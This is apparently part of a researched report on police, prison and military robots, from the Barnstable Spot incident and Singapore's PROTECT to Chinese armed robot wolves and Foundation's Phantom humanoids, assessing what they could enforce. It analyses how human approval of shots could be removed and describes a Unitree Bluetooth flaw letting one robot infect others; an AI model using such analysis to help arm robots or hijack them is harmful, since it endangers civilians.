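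The most informative case took place in Barnstable, Massachusetts, in March 2024. A man had fired at police and barricaded himself in a house. State troopers steered a Spot robot called Roscoe through the two main floors, found nobody and sent it down to the basement, where the man was with a rifle. He knocked the robot over, and it got up and started to climb the stairs. He knocked it over again and shot it three times, which cut off its communications. Police pumped tear gas into the house and arrested him.

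Roscoe did what the police needed, since it found the gunman and took bullets that might have hit an officer or a police dog. This is good field evidence that a quadruped can search an ordinary house under human control. The incident also suggests that such a robot would struggle to restrain someone, because one man twice put it on the floor without using his weapon. He left the house because of the gas, and officers were waiting outside.

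### Dallas, San Francisco and the rules on force

A robot needs much less skill to kill a person than to arrest one. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then hid in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge. The robot only had to roll along a corridor, and people made every decision. It was probably the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers, treating the killing much like any other use of deadly force.

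In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with remotely controlled robots when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work. The police department had no armed robots but said it might fit its bomb-disposal robots with explosives in extreme cases. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and banned the practice.

American rules on using force with robots are still mostly local. A California law in effect since 2022 requires a city's elected leaders to approve a policy for its police robots and review it every year. San Francisco's voters loosened the limits on police drones and surveillance technology in 2024, but the measure did not authorise lethal robots. Makers also set restrictions. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robot dog, Spot, although armies have mounted rifles on other robot dogs.

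These rules depend on elected bodies that can overrule the police. A ruler who controlled both could drop the rules, and the Dallas method would work with equipment that many bomb squads already own. The method would be of little use for governing a hostile city day by day, because it can only threaten people with death, while police mostly need people to move, stop or come with them.

### Prison robots in South Korea and Singapore

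Prisons are easier for robots than streets because the floors are level, the routes are fixed and the guards know everyone inside. South Korea planned a month-long trial at a prison in Pohang in 2012, with three wheeled robots about 1.5 metres tall. The robots were to patrol the corridors at night, look for signs of violence or suicide and alert human guards, who could speak to prisoners through them. Their developers never intended them to restrain anyone. The project cost about 1 billion won (roughly $850,000 at the time) and does not appear to have led to regular use.

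Singapore's prison service has built PROTECT, a robot that can use force. It is 157 centimetres tall and weighs 510 kilograms, according to Mujibah's *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons* (2026). A three-month trial was due to begin in October 2026, with one robot in each of three undisclosed prisons.

PROTECT patrols set routes by itself and steers around obstacles, while officers in a control centre watch its video and can take over. If a fight breaks out, an officer can send it to the scene and give orders through its loudspeaker. If the prisoners ignore the orders, the officer can use a powerful sound device, a distracting light or pepper spray, under what the Singapore Prison Service (2026) calls "established rules of engagement". The spray reaches five metres and lasts about 20 seconds, which is intended to cover the time until officers arrive.

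The robot's weight makes it harder to push over in a crowd than a light humanoid. If its wheels are 70 centimetres apart, a steady push one metre above the ground would have to exceed about 1,750 newtons to tip it, compared with 34 newtons for the 35-kilogram humanoid considered earlier. With spray, as with a net, the robot would not have to catch an attacker's wrist, but spray drifts and could hurt the victim of the assault.

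The evidence so far is a staged demonstration in September, in which officers controlled the robot remotely while two colleagues pretended to fight. The robot knocked through a plastic chair and sprayed the pair with water. The prison service told Mujibah that the robot could not yet detect an incident and respond on its own.

The robot may encounter few assaults during the trial. Singapore's prisons recorded 76.7 assaults per 10,000 inmates in 2025, up from 54.4 a year earlier. If the three prisons held 2,000 inmates each, they would have about 12 assaults in three months, and some of those would happen in cells or while the robot was elsewhere. Those incidents would be enough to reveal obvious faults, but far too few to show whether PROTECT reduces violence.

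### Singapore's humanoids for 2028

Singapore also wants humanoids to work beside its police, prison and civil defence officers by 2028. The Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which develops technology for these services, opened a centre for this work on 30 September 2026. The government has committed S$100 million to it, according to *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (Sun, 2026). The engineering company ST Engineering has signed an agreement to work with HTX, and other partners include the American companies FieldAI and General Robotics and the French AI developer Mistral AI. HTX trains its models on Nvidia chips that it controls.

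The tasks it has chosen say a lot about what its engineers expect to be feasible:

| Service | Planned work for humanoids | Work left to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Collecting evidence after an explosion | Judging the scene and leading the investigation |
| Prisons | Searching cells, checking yards | Dealing with inmates, rehabilitation |
| Civil defence | Containing and sampling chemicals, restocking ambulances | Command and care of people |

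None of these jobs involves holding a person who resists. Several, such as collecting bomb fragments, can also be done slowly. According to InternetUA, the police prototype works by remote control and can kneel to pick up the fragments. For cell searches, HTX plans to improve the robots' hands, finger movements and sense of touch. This plan supports Brooks's view that cameras alone are not enough for finding hidden things, though it reflects only the current judgment of the agency's engineers.

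The schedule has probably slipped. In May 2025, HTX expected to introduce remotely operated humanoids as soon as mid-2027 and fully autonomous ones by 2029 (Giam, 2025, *Unlocking the future at AI TechXplore & Careers@HTX*). The 2026 announcement promises only that humanoids will do defined tasks in real conditions by 2028. In May 2025, an operator wore a suit that made a small humanoid copy his movements and a headset that showed him what its cameras saw (Sun, *Home Team humanoid robots to be rolled out by mid-2027*). Even the autonomous robots were to have people supervising them and stepping in when necessary.

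Edwin Tong, a home affairs minister in Singapore, says that the robots will support officers and not replace them, and that people will keep the work that needs empathy, judgement and leadership. A later government could drop this policy sooner than it could train the robots to make an arrest, as with the legal limits on Hangzhou's T2. K. Shanmugam, the senior minister responsible, said of the robots that "we have to assume they will also be targeted", and described inviting hackers to test such systems before they enter service (Shanmugam (2026), in *Opening ceremony of the Milipol Tech X Summit 2026*).

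### Why American owners gave up their robots

Owners have given different reasons for ending their deployments:

| Owner | Robot | Ended | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco animal charity | Knightscope | 2017 | Public outcry |
| New York police | Spot | 2021 | Public outcry |
| New York police | K5 | Early 2024 | Trial completed |
| San Antonio airport | Knightscope | 2024 | Poor navigation, communication and badge scanning |
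| Salem, Oregon | Three Daxbots | April 2026 | No further funding |
| Dublin, Ohio | K5 | May 2026 | Did not meet operational needs |

Public objection ended at least two of these deployments, including one in San Francisco, even though the charity using the robot said that vandalism and theft had declined after it arrived, according to Fortune's *San Francisco security robot fired after public outcry* (2017). Objection kept Spot out of New York only briefly, probably because the police could explain what they would use it for.

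The clearest technical failure was at San Antonio's airport, where the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. After a one-month test, the airport turned down a one-year lease for $21,000. That is $2.40 an hour, so price is unlikely to have been the reason.

Elsewhere, cost and technical failure are difficult to separate. A guard robot saves money only if it replaces some of a guard's hours, which it cannot do if a guard has to protect it or deal with everything it finds. Salem's three robots photographed badly parked cars and shared data with police, but complaints about the car park stayed low after the robots were gone, possibly because the city had also slowed the traffic. In Tempe, Arizona, a robot from the same company ordered a man named Adam Pioth to leave the premises. He outwitted it, and the video reached a television comedy show. Pioth said that after this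 the robots would only stop, look at him and move on.

More of the robots were therefore withdrawn because they were of limited use than because they angered the public, although most owners have published too little to be sure. In 2026 Knightscope accordingly bought a company that employs human guards. It now advertises a service in which licensed guards handle incidents on site and call the police when the law requires it.

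## Armed robot dogs in military exercises

An unarmed guard robot depends on people who can come and use force. Armies can avoid this by mounting a rifle on the robot's back. American companies had built an armed robot dog by 2021, but China's army has since shown armed robot dogs in public far more often than US forces have.

### From Golden Dragon to the robot wolves

In May 2024, Chinese soldiers took two robot dogs to Golden Dragon, an annual exercise with Cambodia. One weighed about 15 kilograms and the other about 50, according to Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat*. Soldiers steered the smaller one through mock streets while it sent back video. State television said the smaller robot could also plan a route and avoid obstacles by itself. A picture in Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024) shows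 a robot dog with an assault rifle leading the way into a building.

China's army calls its newer armed quadrupeds "robot wolves". They took part in a drill by the 76th Group Army in July 2025, according to DefenseMirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025), and appeared at a parade in Beijing that September, according to Semafor's *China military parade shows off AI weaponry* (2025). State television describes them as a pack in which a leader finds targets and sends back pictures while others shoot or carry supplies, according to SpaceWar's *Dogs of war* (2025).

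At least two Chinese state arms companies make robots called wolves. Asia Business Daily's *Is a 'Robot War' Near?* describes one from China South Industries. NORINCO, which first showed its wolves in public in late 2022, sells three other models abroad, for attack, scouting and carrying supplies, according to Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026). All the figures below come from makers or state media.

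| Robot | Weight | Payload | Endurance | Range of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dog, Golden Dragon | 15 kg | Not given | 2 to 4 hours | Used for scouting |
| Large dog, Golden Dragon | 50 kg | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| China South wolf | 70 kg | 20 kg | Not given | Up to 100 m |
| NORINCO wolves | Not given | 25 kg | At least 2 hours | Hundreds of metres |

The most ambitious exercise was a practice beach landing in October 2025 by troops who would probably take part in an attack on Taiwan. FDD, a Washington research institute, reports in *State Television Shows Chinese Military Using LiDAR-Equipped Robotic "Wolves"* (2025) that robot wolves fired at the defenders by remote control and carried ammunition to soldiers. One walked ahead of a column of soldiers and seemed to be scouting by itself. Other four-legged robots carried explosives to blast gaps in the beach obstacles,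 according to Army Recognition's *Chinese Military Tests Armed Robot Dogs and FPV Drones in Amphibious Drill* (2025). Asia Business Daily reports that enemy fire destroyed one wolf during the exercise.

China has also sent quadrupeds to its border with India. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) lists eight exercises and demonstrations between September 2024 and April 2026, involving all four main army formations there. In December 2025, robots working above 4,300 metres scouted, cleared mines, attacked and carried medical supplies. In April 2026, a unit in Tibet tested a robot with a loudspeaker weapon meant to drive people out of hiding.

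Younten concludes that the robots are now standard doctrine on this border. The exercises show that many units have used them, but a few dozen robots could have supplied all eight exercises, and none of these accounts gives the number in service. Younten acknowledges that the evidence comes from state media and army accounts that nobody can check independently. He also cites a RAND study that found many ordinary units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous machines. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the displays are partly meant to inspire pride at home and intimidate opponents abroad.

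In July 2026, drones and ground robots went ahead of the infantry in a practice assault on a town, according to *Робопси та безпілотники попереду, далі – піхота* (Матусяк, 2026). China.com's *机器狗扛枪射击太帅了* (2026) shows a brigade of the 78th Group Army firing live ammunition from remotely controlled robot dogs in November. Robotic wolves then rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show, according to CGTN's *China's 'robotic wolves' rehearse ahead of Airshow China* (2026). The show also included a four-legged "robot tiger" with two rocket launchers and a grenade launcher, according to *Китай представил наземных роботов с 93-мм ракетницами и гранатометами* (Карпенко, 2026).

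None of these reports records how many shots the robots fired, how many hit or how many robots broke down. Even *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), on the army's own site, China Military Online, is only a video with a one-sentence caption. The exercises are therefore staged demonstrations.

### The Vision 60 in American trials

The main American armed quadruped is the Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia. In 2021 the company and a gunmaker mounted a rifle on its back. *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators* (Altman and Parken, 2024) reports that by May 2024 the Marines' special operations command had two Vision 60s with gun mounts from Onyx Industries. An Onyx manager said that the robots were "doing tunnel work, as well as perimeter security". The command replied the next day that it was only evaluating the robot, that weapons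 were one of many things it could carry, and that the command was "not fielding this capability at this time".

The Army tried a different use, shooting down small drones. In August 2024, it tested a Vision 60 with a rifle turret for this purpose at Fort Drum in New York, and it later sent one to Saudi Arabia for more tests. Shooting down drones requires fast automatic aiming, but these tests provide little evidence about whether a robot could control people.

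Armed robot dogs seem to have gone no further than trials. Ghost Robotics supplies US special forces with rugged robots, but it makes fewer than Unitree and they are more expensive, according to *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). In April 2026, Semafor reported that the US military was still testing quadrupeds for reconnaissance. According to *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026), the Marines pursued their first production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles in June, but it was for self-driving vehicles worth $20 million rather than legged robots.

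Martina reports that the US Army Research Laboratory helped pay for the university research behind both the machines of Ghost Robotics, an American company, and the most successful dogs of Unitree, a Chinese one. The results were public, so Unitree could legally use them. It now sells its Go2 for $1,600. An army can afford to lose robots on a beach at such prices, which may explain some of the difference between the American and Chinese programmes.

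### Gaza and other armies

Israel's army has used the Vision 60 in Gaza. In March 2024, Haaretz reported that soldiers were sending the robots into buildings and tunnels to avoid endangering people and real dogs. The reports described unarmed scouts. Wartime use in a ruined city is better evidence than an exercise, but this deployment supports only the claim that quadrupeds can look around inside buildings.

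Other armies have mostly stopped at the same point. India deployed about 100 robot dogs in high border areas in 2024 to keep watch and carry supplies, and in October of that year it was still considering whether to arm them, according to Younten. Janes (2026) reports that at least five quadrupeds that looked identical to Unitree's B2 helped Emirati and Azerbaijani soldiers clear buildings in an exercise near Abu Dhabi in early 2026, but does not mention weapons on the robots. Russia has shown a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher, but the robot was a Chinese model sold online.

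### Who aims and who fires

An armed robot dog automates most of a soldier's movements before it automates his decisions. Its controller places the feet, and its navigation software can follow a route and avoid obstacles, though in many of the exercises a soldier steered. A detector searches the camera image for people and vehicles, and motors in the gun mount keep the barrel pointed at the one the software has locked on to.

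Onyx's system alerts a human operator when it finds a target, and the operator decides whether to shoot. NORINCO says its robot wolves also lock on to targets, send information to their controllers and wait for permission to fire.

The operator can still refuse to fire, which matters to the coup argument, but this check is weak. Software chooses the target, and the operator judges it from a picture that may not show what happened a minute earlier. If one operator supervises ten robots and each flags one person a minute, he has six seconds for each decision. He may also be far away, since Onyx's manager said that someone could run the system "from anywhere in the world".

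The need for a person's permission to fire is also only a rule in the software. A gun that can find a person, lock on and wait for permission could also fire without it. American policy doesn't rule this out, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but not a person's approval of every shot. Armies do have reasons to keep a person in charge, such as the risk that the robot shoots their own soldiers by mistake. Younten notes that Chinese doctrine so far uses robots to support human decisions, not to replace them. But a ruler whose army refused to fire would have a reason to remove the need for permission.

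### Recoil, aim and endurance

When a rifle fires, the robot under it recoils at a speed of

*v* = *p* / *M*

where *p* is the momentum of the bullet and the gas behind it, and *M* is the mass of the robot and gun. For an ordinary assault rifle, *p* is about 6 kilogram-metres per second. A 15-kilogram robot dog would lurch backwards at about 0.4 metres per second after a single shot, but a 70-kilogram wolf at less than 0.1.

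Automatic fire is harder for the robot to withstand. At 650 rounds a minute, the recoil averages about 65 newtons. By the tipping formula for a standing robot, a 15-kilogram dog starts to tip at about 59 newtons if the gun is half a metre up and the hind feet are 20 centimetres behind the centre of mass. The wolf could withstand about 290 newtons with the gun at 70 centimetres and the feet 30 centimetres back. Recoil is therefore a good reason to use a heavier robot, but it doesn't rule out arming one.

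Aiming from a moving body is more difficult. A barrel that points in the wrong direction by an angle *θ* misses a target at distance *R* by

miss = *R* tan *θ*

At 100 metres, an error of one degree puts the bullet 1.7 metres off target. To hit a chest 50 centimetres wide, the barrel has to point within about 0.14 degrees of its centre, and a trotting robot can tilt by several degrees with each step. The robot can stop before shooting, or its mount can measure the tilt and correct for it, as tank guns have done for decades. State television's claim of accurate fire at 100 metres is plausible for a wolf standing still. Clips of wolves shooting at dummies do not show whether they can shoot that accurately while moving.

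The radio link adds a delay. If the operator's picture is 0.3 seconds old, a person running at 5 metres per second has moved 1.5 metres since it was captured. So software has to aim at a running person, though a remote operator can still decide whether to shoot.

An armed robot dog may run out of ammunition before its battery runs down. A 30-round magazine lasts less than three seconds on automatic fire, and a robot without hands can't change it. A larger drum would last longer, but a soldier would still have to reload the gun.

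NORINCO's robot wolf runs for at least two hours on a battery, and Younten puts the limit for military robot dogs at under five hours. A robot that kept moving for 24 hours would need 12 two-hour batteries, but one that mostly stood at a gate would need fewer because standing takes less energy.

State television says the wolves can approach an enemy stealthily. Army Recognition disagrees, calling legged robots slow, noisy, easy to detect with heat sensors and fragile under fire. If a robot makes 70 decibels at one metre, like a vacuum cleaner, it would still be about 40 decibels at 30 metres, which is easy to hear in a quiet building. Noise matters less in police work, where the police may want people to know the robot is coming.

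The pack leader can receive commands from up to two kilometres away, according to state television as quoted by CNMRA. Concrete walls and hills would shorten that distance. Jahara Matisek, a US Air Force officer, told The Independent that the robots suit urban scouting and remote weapons, but that short battery life, vulnerable communications and small payloads limit them. If the link fails, the person who has to approve each shot can no longer do so. The robot then either cannot fire or fires on permission given beforehand, so jamming gives an army a reason to remove the human check.

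### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot companies published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They also promised to check, where possible, what customers planned to do with them. Ghost Robotics did not sign. The letter included no penalty for breaking these promises and named nobody to monitor compliance.

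Boston Dynamics appears to have kept its pledge not to weaponize its robots, and police use its Spot as an unarmed scout. Army Recognition mentions Western trials with armed "derivatives" of the company's robots, but identifies none.

Accounts of Unitree's ties to the Chinese military conflict. ThePrint (2024) identified the robot dogs at Golden Dragon as Unitree's, but the company denied supplying the army. Younten writes that Unitree has since confirmed supplying army units through universities with military links. In June 2026, the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. Martina reports that state television has shown an armed Unitree robot with Chinese troops, and that the company says its robots are for civilian use.

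Unitree may have technically kept its promise if soldiers bought ordinary robots through dealers and added the guns themselves. This explanation works for the Go2, which anyone can buy, but less well for the newer AS2-W. *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version appeared in military drills in Mongolia weeks before Unitree released the robot. If that robot was an AS2-W, the army probably got the model or its design before the public could.

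In either case, the pledge has done little to keep guns off robot dogs. A company can refuse to sell to an army, but it can't easily control how a $1,600 machine is used after a shop sells it. State arms companies that never signed can also build their own robot dogs.

### The flaw in Unitree's robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a serious flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Someone nearby could take complete control of a robot's computer and read its data, change its behaviour or block updates. The infected robot could then automatically infect others within range.

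The researchers said that they had warned Unitree in May and that the company had stopped answering in July. Days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon.

A flaw like this, which lets one robot infect another, would be especially dangerous to a force that stores identical robots together. If each infected robot infected one more every minute, one robot brought in by an intruder could take over a depot of 1,000 in about ten minutes (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In RAND's scenario of a mass hijacking, many robots share a flaw. This flaw was a real example, although it worked only over short distances.

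Purpose-built robot wolves may have no Bluetooth connection, and an army could remove the Bluetooth chip from commercial robots or install its own software. But doing this properly takes time and skilled engineers, which reduces the advantage of buying cheap robots in a hurry. A ruler who armed thousands of commercial robots during a crisis would risk his opponents switching them off or turning them against his own men.

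Countries that import the robots also depend on a foreign company to fix the software. FDD warns that Chinese makers of lidar, which many of these robots use to navigate, could also put backdoors in their products. It does not report finding any in a robot, but a government that cannot inspect the software would have to trust the supplier.

### What an armed quadruped can enforce

Among enforcement tasks, scouting rooms has the best evidence, which comes from Gaza and from American police. A quadruped can climb to a flat, look into each open room and show the soldiers outside who is there. Without an arm, it cannot open a closed door or search a drawer, and carrying a rifle uses payload capacity that an arm would need.

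A gun lets a robot threaten people. An armed robot wolf with a loudspeaker could tell people to leave a street, and most would probably obey. It could also block a bridge or an alley until its battery ran down. It is probably best suited to enforcing a curfew under which soldiers may shoot anyone who goes outside, because the software then has to detect people but not identify them.

An armed robot dog is less useful when its owner does not want to kill. NORINCO's robot wolf has a top speed of 15 kilometres per hour, so at the end of a typical California foot chase, someone running at 5 metres per second would be nearly 30 metres ahead. The robot could shoot the runner but could not grab him. In a crowd, people who doubted that the operator would fire could push the robot over, as the gunman in Barnstable did to a police Spot, and take its rifle. The loudspeaker weapon tested in Tibet might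 drive people back without killing them, but no published evidence shows how a crowd would react to it.

These robots still can't restrain people. At the Beijing fair in August 2026, companies promoted robots for "restraining suspects", according to Global Times, but even the robot dog that fires nets needs officers to take over. If a man surrenders to a robot wolf, it can't search him for a knife, handcuff him or lead him to a van. If twenty people surrender, it has to keep its gun on all of them until soldiers arrive.

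## Humanoid soldiers: the Phantom and the US Army's competition

A robot wolf can hold a prisoner at gunpoint, but it has no hands to search or handcuff him. A humanoid soldier would have hands, and in principle it could use the same ladders and rifles as the people it replaced. Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, is trying to build one. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, told TIME there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers", according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*.

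### The Phantom MK-1

Foundation's first robot, the Phantom MK-1, is about 175 centimetres tall, weighs 80 kilograms and walks at up to 1.7 metres per second, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. It uses eight cameras and no lidar. A language model turns instructions into movements, and a person can also steer the robot. It costs about $150,000 to buy, or $100,000 a year to lease.

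Foundation says the robot's motors produce a turning force of up to 160 newton-metres. If the shoulder has motors that strong, an arm 60 centimetres long could resist a pull of about 267 newtons (160 / 0.6), ignoring the arm's own weight, which is more than the 200-newton pull of the struggling man considered earlier. But if the robot's feet reached 10 centimetres beyond its centre of mass, the tipping formula shows that a pull of only 78 newtons, one metre up, would start to tip it, so it would have to lean or step long before its arm gave way.

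### The disputed test in Ukraine

Foundation told TIME in March 2026 that it had delivered two MK-1s to Ukraine in February, according to UNITED24 Media's *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine*. Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions* repeated that the robots would scout the front lines. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, recorded the delivery as fact.

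By late May the claim was more modest. Komersant Ukrainian's *Humanoid robots in the war against Russia*, citing CNBC, describes a "pilot demonstration" that had American support and involved Ukrainian officials. According to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told CNBC that the tests had proved the robots could collect supplies in places where soldiers risk their lives to do so.

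The company also conceded that the MK-1 could carry only about 20 kilograms, was not waterproof and had too little battery life for large-scale use, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026).

The test may never have happened. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reported on 14 November that Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with the team, said the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc replied by email that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo."

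LeBlanc's answer does not settle where the robots went, but LeBlanc concedes that there was no demonstration, which is hard to reconcile with what Pathak told CNBC. The trip therefore does not count as field service. It remains a claim by the robots' makers, one of whom has partly withdrawn it.

The number of news reports made the claim look stronger than it was. The effect of a report on the odds that a claim is true is

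odds after = odds before × *P*(report if true) / *P*(report if false)

The early reports of the Ukraine test all trace back to Foundation's executives, so together they are no stronger evidence than the company's own statement. Suppose a company is twice as likely to announce a delivery that happened as one that did not. Its announcement doubles the odds that the delivery happened, and five outlets repeating the announcement don't raise them further. If the five outlets had each checked independently, with the same reliability, they would multiply the odds by 32 (2⁵).

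Ten days after Focal News published its report, InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) still described the test as fact. It reported that the test had shown the robots needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall. These lessons are plausible, but Foundation could have learned them on rough ground in California. The company had no reason to invent these weaknesses, so its admissions are more credible than its account of the trip.

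### Contracts, the border and a mortar

In April 2026 a Fox Business presenter announced that Foundation had "just secured a $24 million contract with the Pentagon." According to Focal News, federal spending records list no such contract with Foundation, but its subsidiary Boardwalk Robotics holds four contracts together worth $3.22 million. Pentagon contracts can take around three months to appear in public records, but seven months had passed by then. Focal News adds that Boardwalk's research partner, the Florida institute IHMC, had secured its own funding a year earlier, so the $24 million figure may combine the funds of separate organisations.

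The Next Web describes the $24 million as several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, some of which came with the purchase of Boardwalk. In September, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) still described it as a single contract.

The company had exaggerated in its publicity before. In 2024 it claimed in fundraising material that General Motors had promised to invest and had ordered $300 million worth of robots. General Motors denied this, and LeBlanc said he was "embarrassed" by the material.

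Foundation has also offered its robots for policing the Mexican border, where they would patrol rough terrain and alert agents to people crossing. In August 2026 Pathak said the company had shown the technology to the Department of Homeland Security and was starting to negotiate contracts with national security agencies. The department replied that it had no pilots or active prime contracts with Foundation, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026). Cameras, drones and robot dogs can already do this kind of observing and reporting.

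Foundation has promoted the MK-1 as a mortar loader, but during a visit in July a robot failed to complete the task within 15 minutes, according to Focal News. This is one of the few performances that outsiders have described. A human crew can sustain about 15 rounds a minute with an 81-millimetre mortar, or about 225 in 15 minutes. One failure is not enough to estimate a reliable success rate, but Foundation had chosen this task to show what its robot could do.

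### The MK-2

Foundation presented the Phantom MK-2 in November 2026. The company says that the new robot resists rain and dust, costs half as much in materials and parts, can learn some operations from 60 demonstrations, and can carry 91 kilograms. Reports in the spring about the company's plans had given two lower figures for the payload, 175 pounds (79 kilograms) and double the MK-1's, or about 40 kilograms.

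If the latest figure is right, the MK-2 could lift the typical man who resisted arrest in the California logs, even if he went limp. Lifting a man who fights back is harder because his weight shifts and he can push against the robot. The company has published no test of either kind of lift.

Foundation had planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026, but initial production of the MK-2 is now due to start in early 2027. The company may struggle to pay for it. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that Foundation missed its payroll on 30 October. In December the company announced that its largest investor had joined the board and that it was looking for a permanent finance chief. Pathak said in May that he aimed to reach American front lines within 12 to 18 months, which now looks unlikely.

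The company says that a person will keep the final decision about armed robots' use of force, but Pathak told CNBC that the robots would have to decide by themselves in some situations where time was short. A ruler could apply this exception to many cases, such as a crowd rushing a barricade, where time is always short.

Eric Trump, a son of the US president, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged that the company's contracts were "corruption in plain sight." Foundation answered that Eric Trump had invested before he became an adviser.

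### The Army's competition

The US Army has taken a more cautious route to humanoid soldiers. In August 2025, it launched the xTechHumanoid competition with the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, a group from across the armed forces. The competition aimed to find prototypes of "militarized humanoids" and measure how mature the technology was, according to *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025). The intended jobs were scouting, bomb disposal, logistics and other dangerous work, according to *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026). The named jobs did not include arresting people or controlling crowds.

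Companies first submitted a five-page paper and an optional short video. The Army received 103 papers and chose ten finalists based on technical merit, relevance to its operations and ability to expand production, according to AviationPros' *U.S. Army xTech Humanoid Competition Announces Hydroplane as Finalist* (2026). Each finalist received $25,000.

Nine of the ten finalists presented at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026. The schedule in NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9* gave each finalist 70 minutes for a demonstration, a pitch and questions from a panel of military experts and users. This was a better test than a company's video because the audience could ask questions and the Army chose the place. But the Army's announcement describes the winning technologies and gives no scores, completion times or counts of falls, so the public evidence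 is still only a staged demonstration.

The Army named five winners on 29 September. InternetUA lists what each one built, and only IHMC entered a complete humanoid:

| Winner | Entry | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| IHMC | Alex, a humanoid with ballistic protection | Dangerous jobs under fire |
| ACEs Group | Power system for humanoids | Short battery life |
| Hydroplane | Light, compact generators | Charging far from a base |
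| RAS Labs | Fingertip sensors for pressure, shape and slipping | Hands that cannot feel |
| Velocity Explorations | Software that turns a commander's intent into robot actions | Dependence on operators |

These choices address weaknesses seen in robots in factories and laboratories. Two of the five winners supply power. A fingertip that detects slipping could let a robot hold a wrist with less force, tightening its grip only when the wrist began to move. Velocity's software matters most to the coup argument because, if it worked well, a commander could give an order to many robots at once, with fewer people in between who might refuse.

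The rules offered small prizes of up to $75,000 for a winning humanoid and $30,000 for a winning component. Any later contracts could total up to $1.25 million, enough to buy about eight Phantoms. *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家* (SUN MEDIA, 2026) reports that the Humanoid Community of Collaboration plans to work next on the power and energy limits that could keep humanoids out of operations. The Army has not announced an order for humanoids. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scheduled a joint demonstration of uncrewed ground vehicles in North Dakota for October.

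### Alex and the weight of armour

Alex weighs 85 kilograms. It has 29 joints with strong, lightly geared motors, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). Most of its development money comes from the Navy's research office, not the Army, through a project worth several million dollars, according to Rick's Blog. AI and a human operator control it together. On IHMC's previous humanoid, Nadia, the operator walked on a flat floor while the software adjusted each of the robot's steps to the rocks under its feet, according to Rick's Blog's *IHMC’s Nadia wins 2025 Humanoid Robotics Industry Award*.

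The Phantom did not win the Army's competition, but its maker, Foundation, is connected to the winner, IHMC. Foundation's subsidiary Boardwalk is IHMC's commercial partner for Alex, so Foundation could gain from IHMC's research even if its own robots disappoint.

The published descriptions of Alex do not specify which bullets its armour stops, and this makes a large difference. A plate that stops rifle bullets weighs about 2.5 kilograms and covers roughly 0.077 square metres, or 32 kilograms per square metre. Covering 1.2 square metres, about the front and back of a person-sized robot, would add 39 kilograms and bring Alex to 124. Since heat in a motor rises with the square of the force, the leg motors would produce about twice as much heat in the same posture:

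(124 / 85)² ≈ 2.1

Soft armour against pistols weighs perhaps a sixth as much. Designers can also protect only the battery, the computer and the radio, because a bullet through an empty part of a robot's shell does little harm. Such protection would have helped the police Spot in Barnstable, which lost communications after three shots.

### Human shape against turrets and tracks

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives the main military argument for a human shape. Stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors "were created for human movement", she told CNBC, so humanoids could have advantages there over tracked and four-legged robots. Hands would also let a robot use weapons and tools that an army already owns, and do tasks such as changing a rifle's magazine.

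An 80-kilogram humanoid holding the rifle 1.4 metres above the ground would start to tip backwards at about 56 newtons of recoil, slightly less than the 65-newton average of automatic fire. It would have to lean forwards, as soldiers do.

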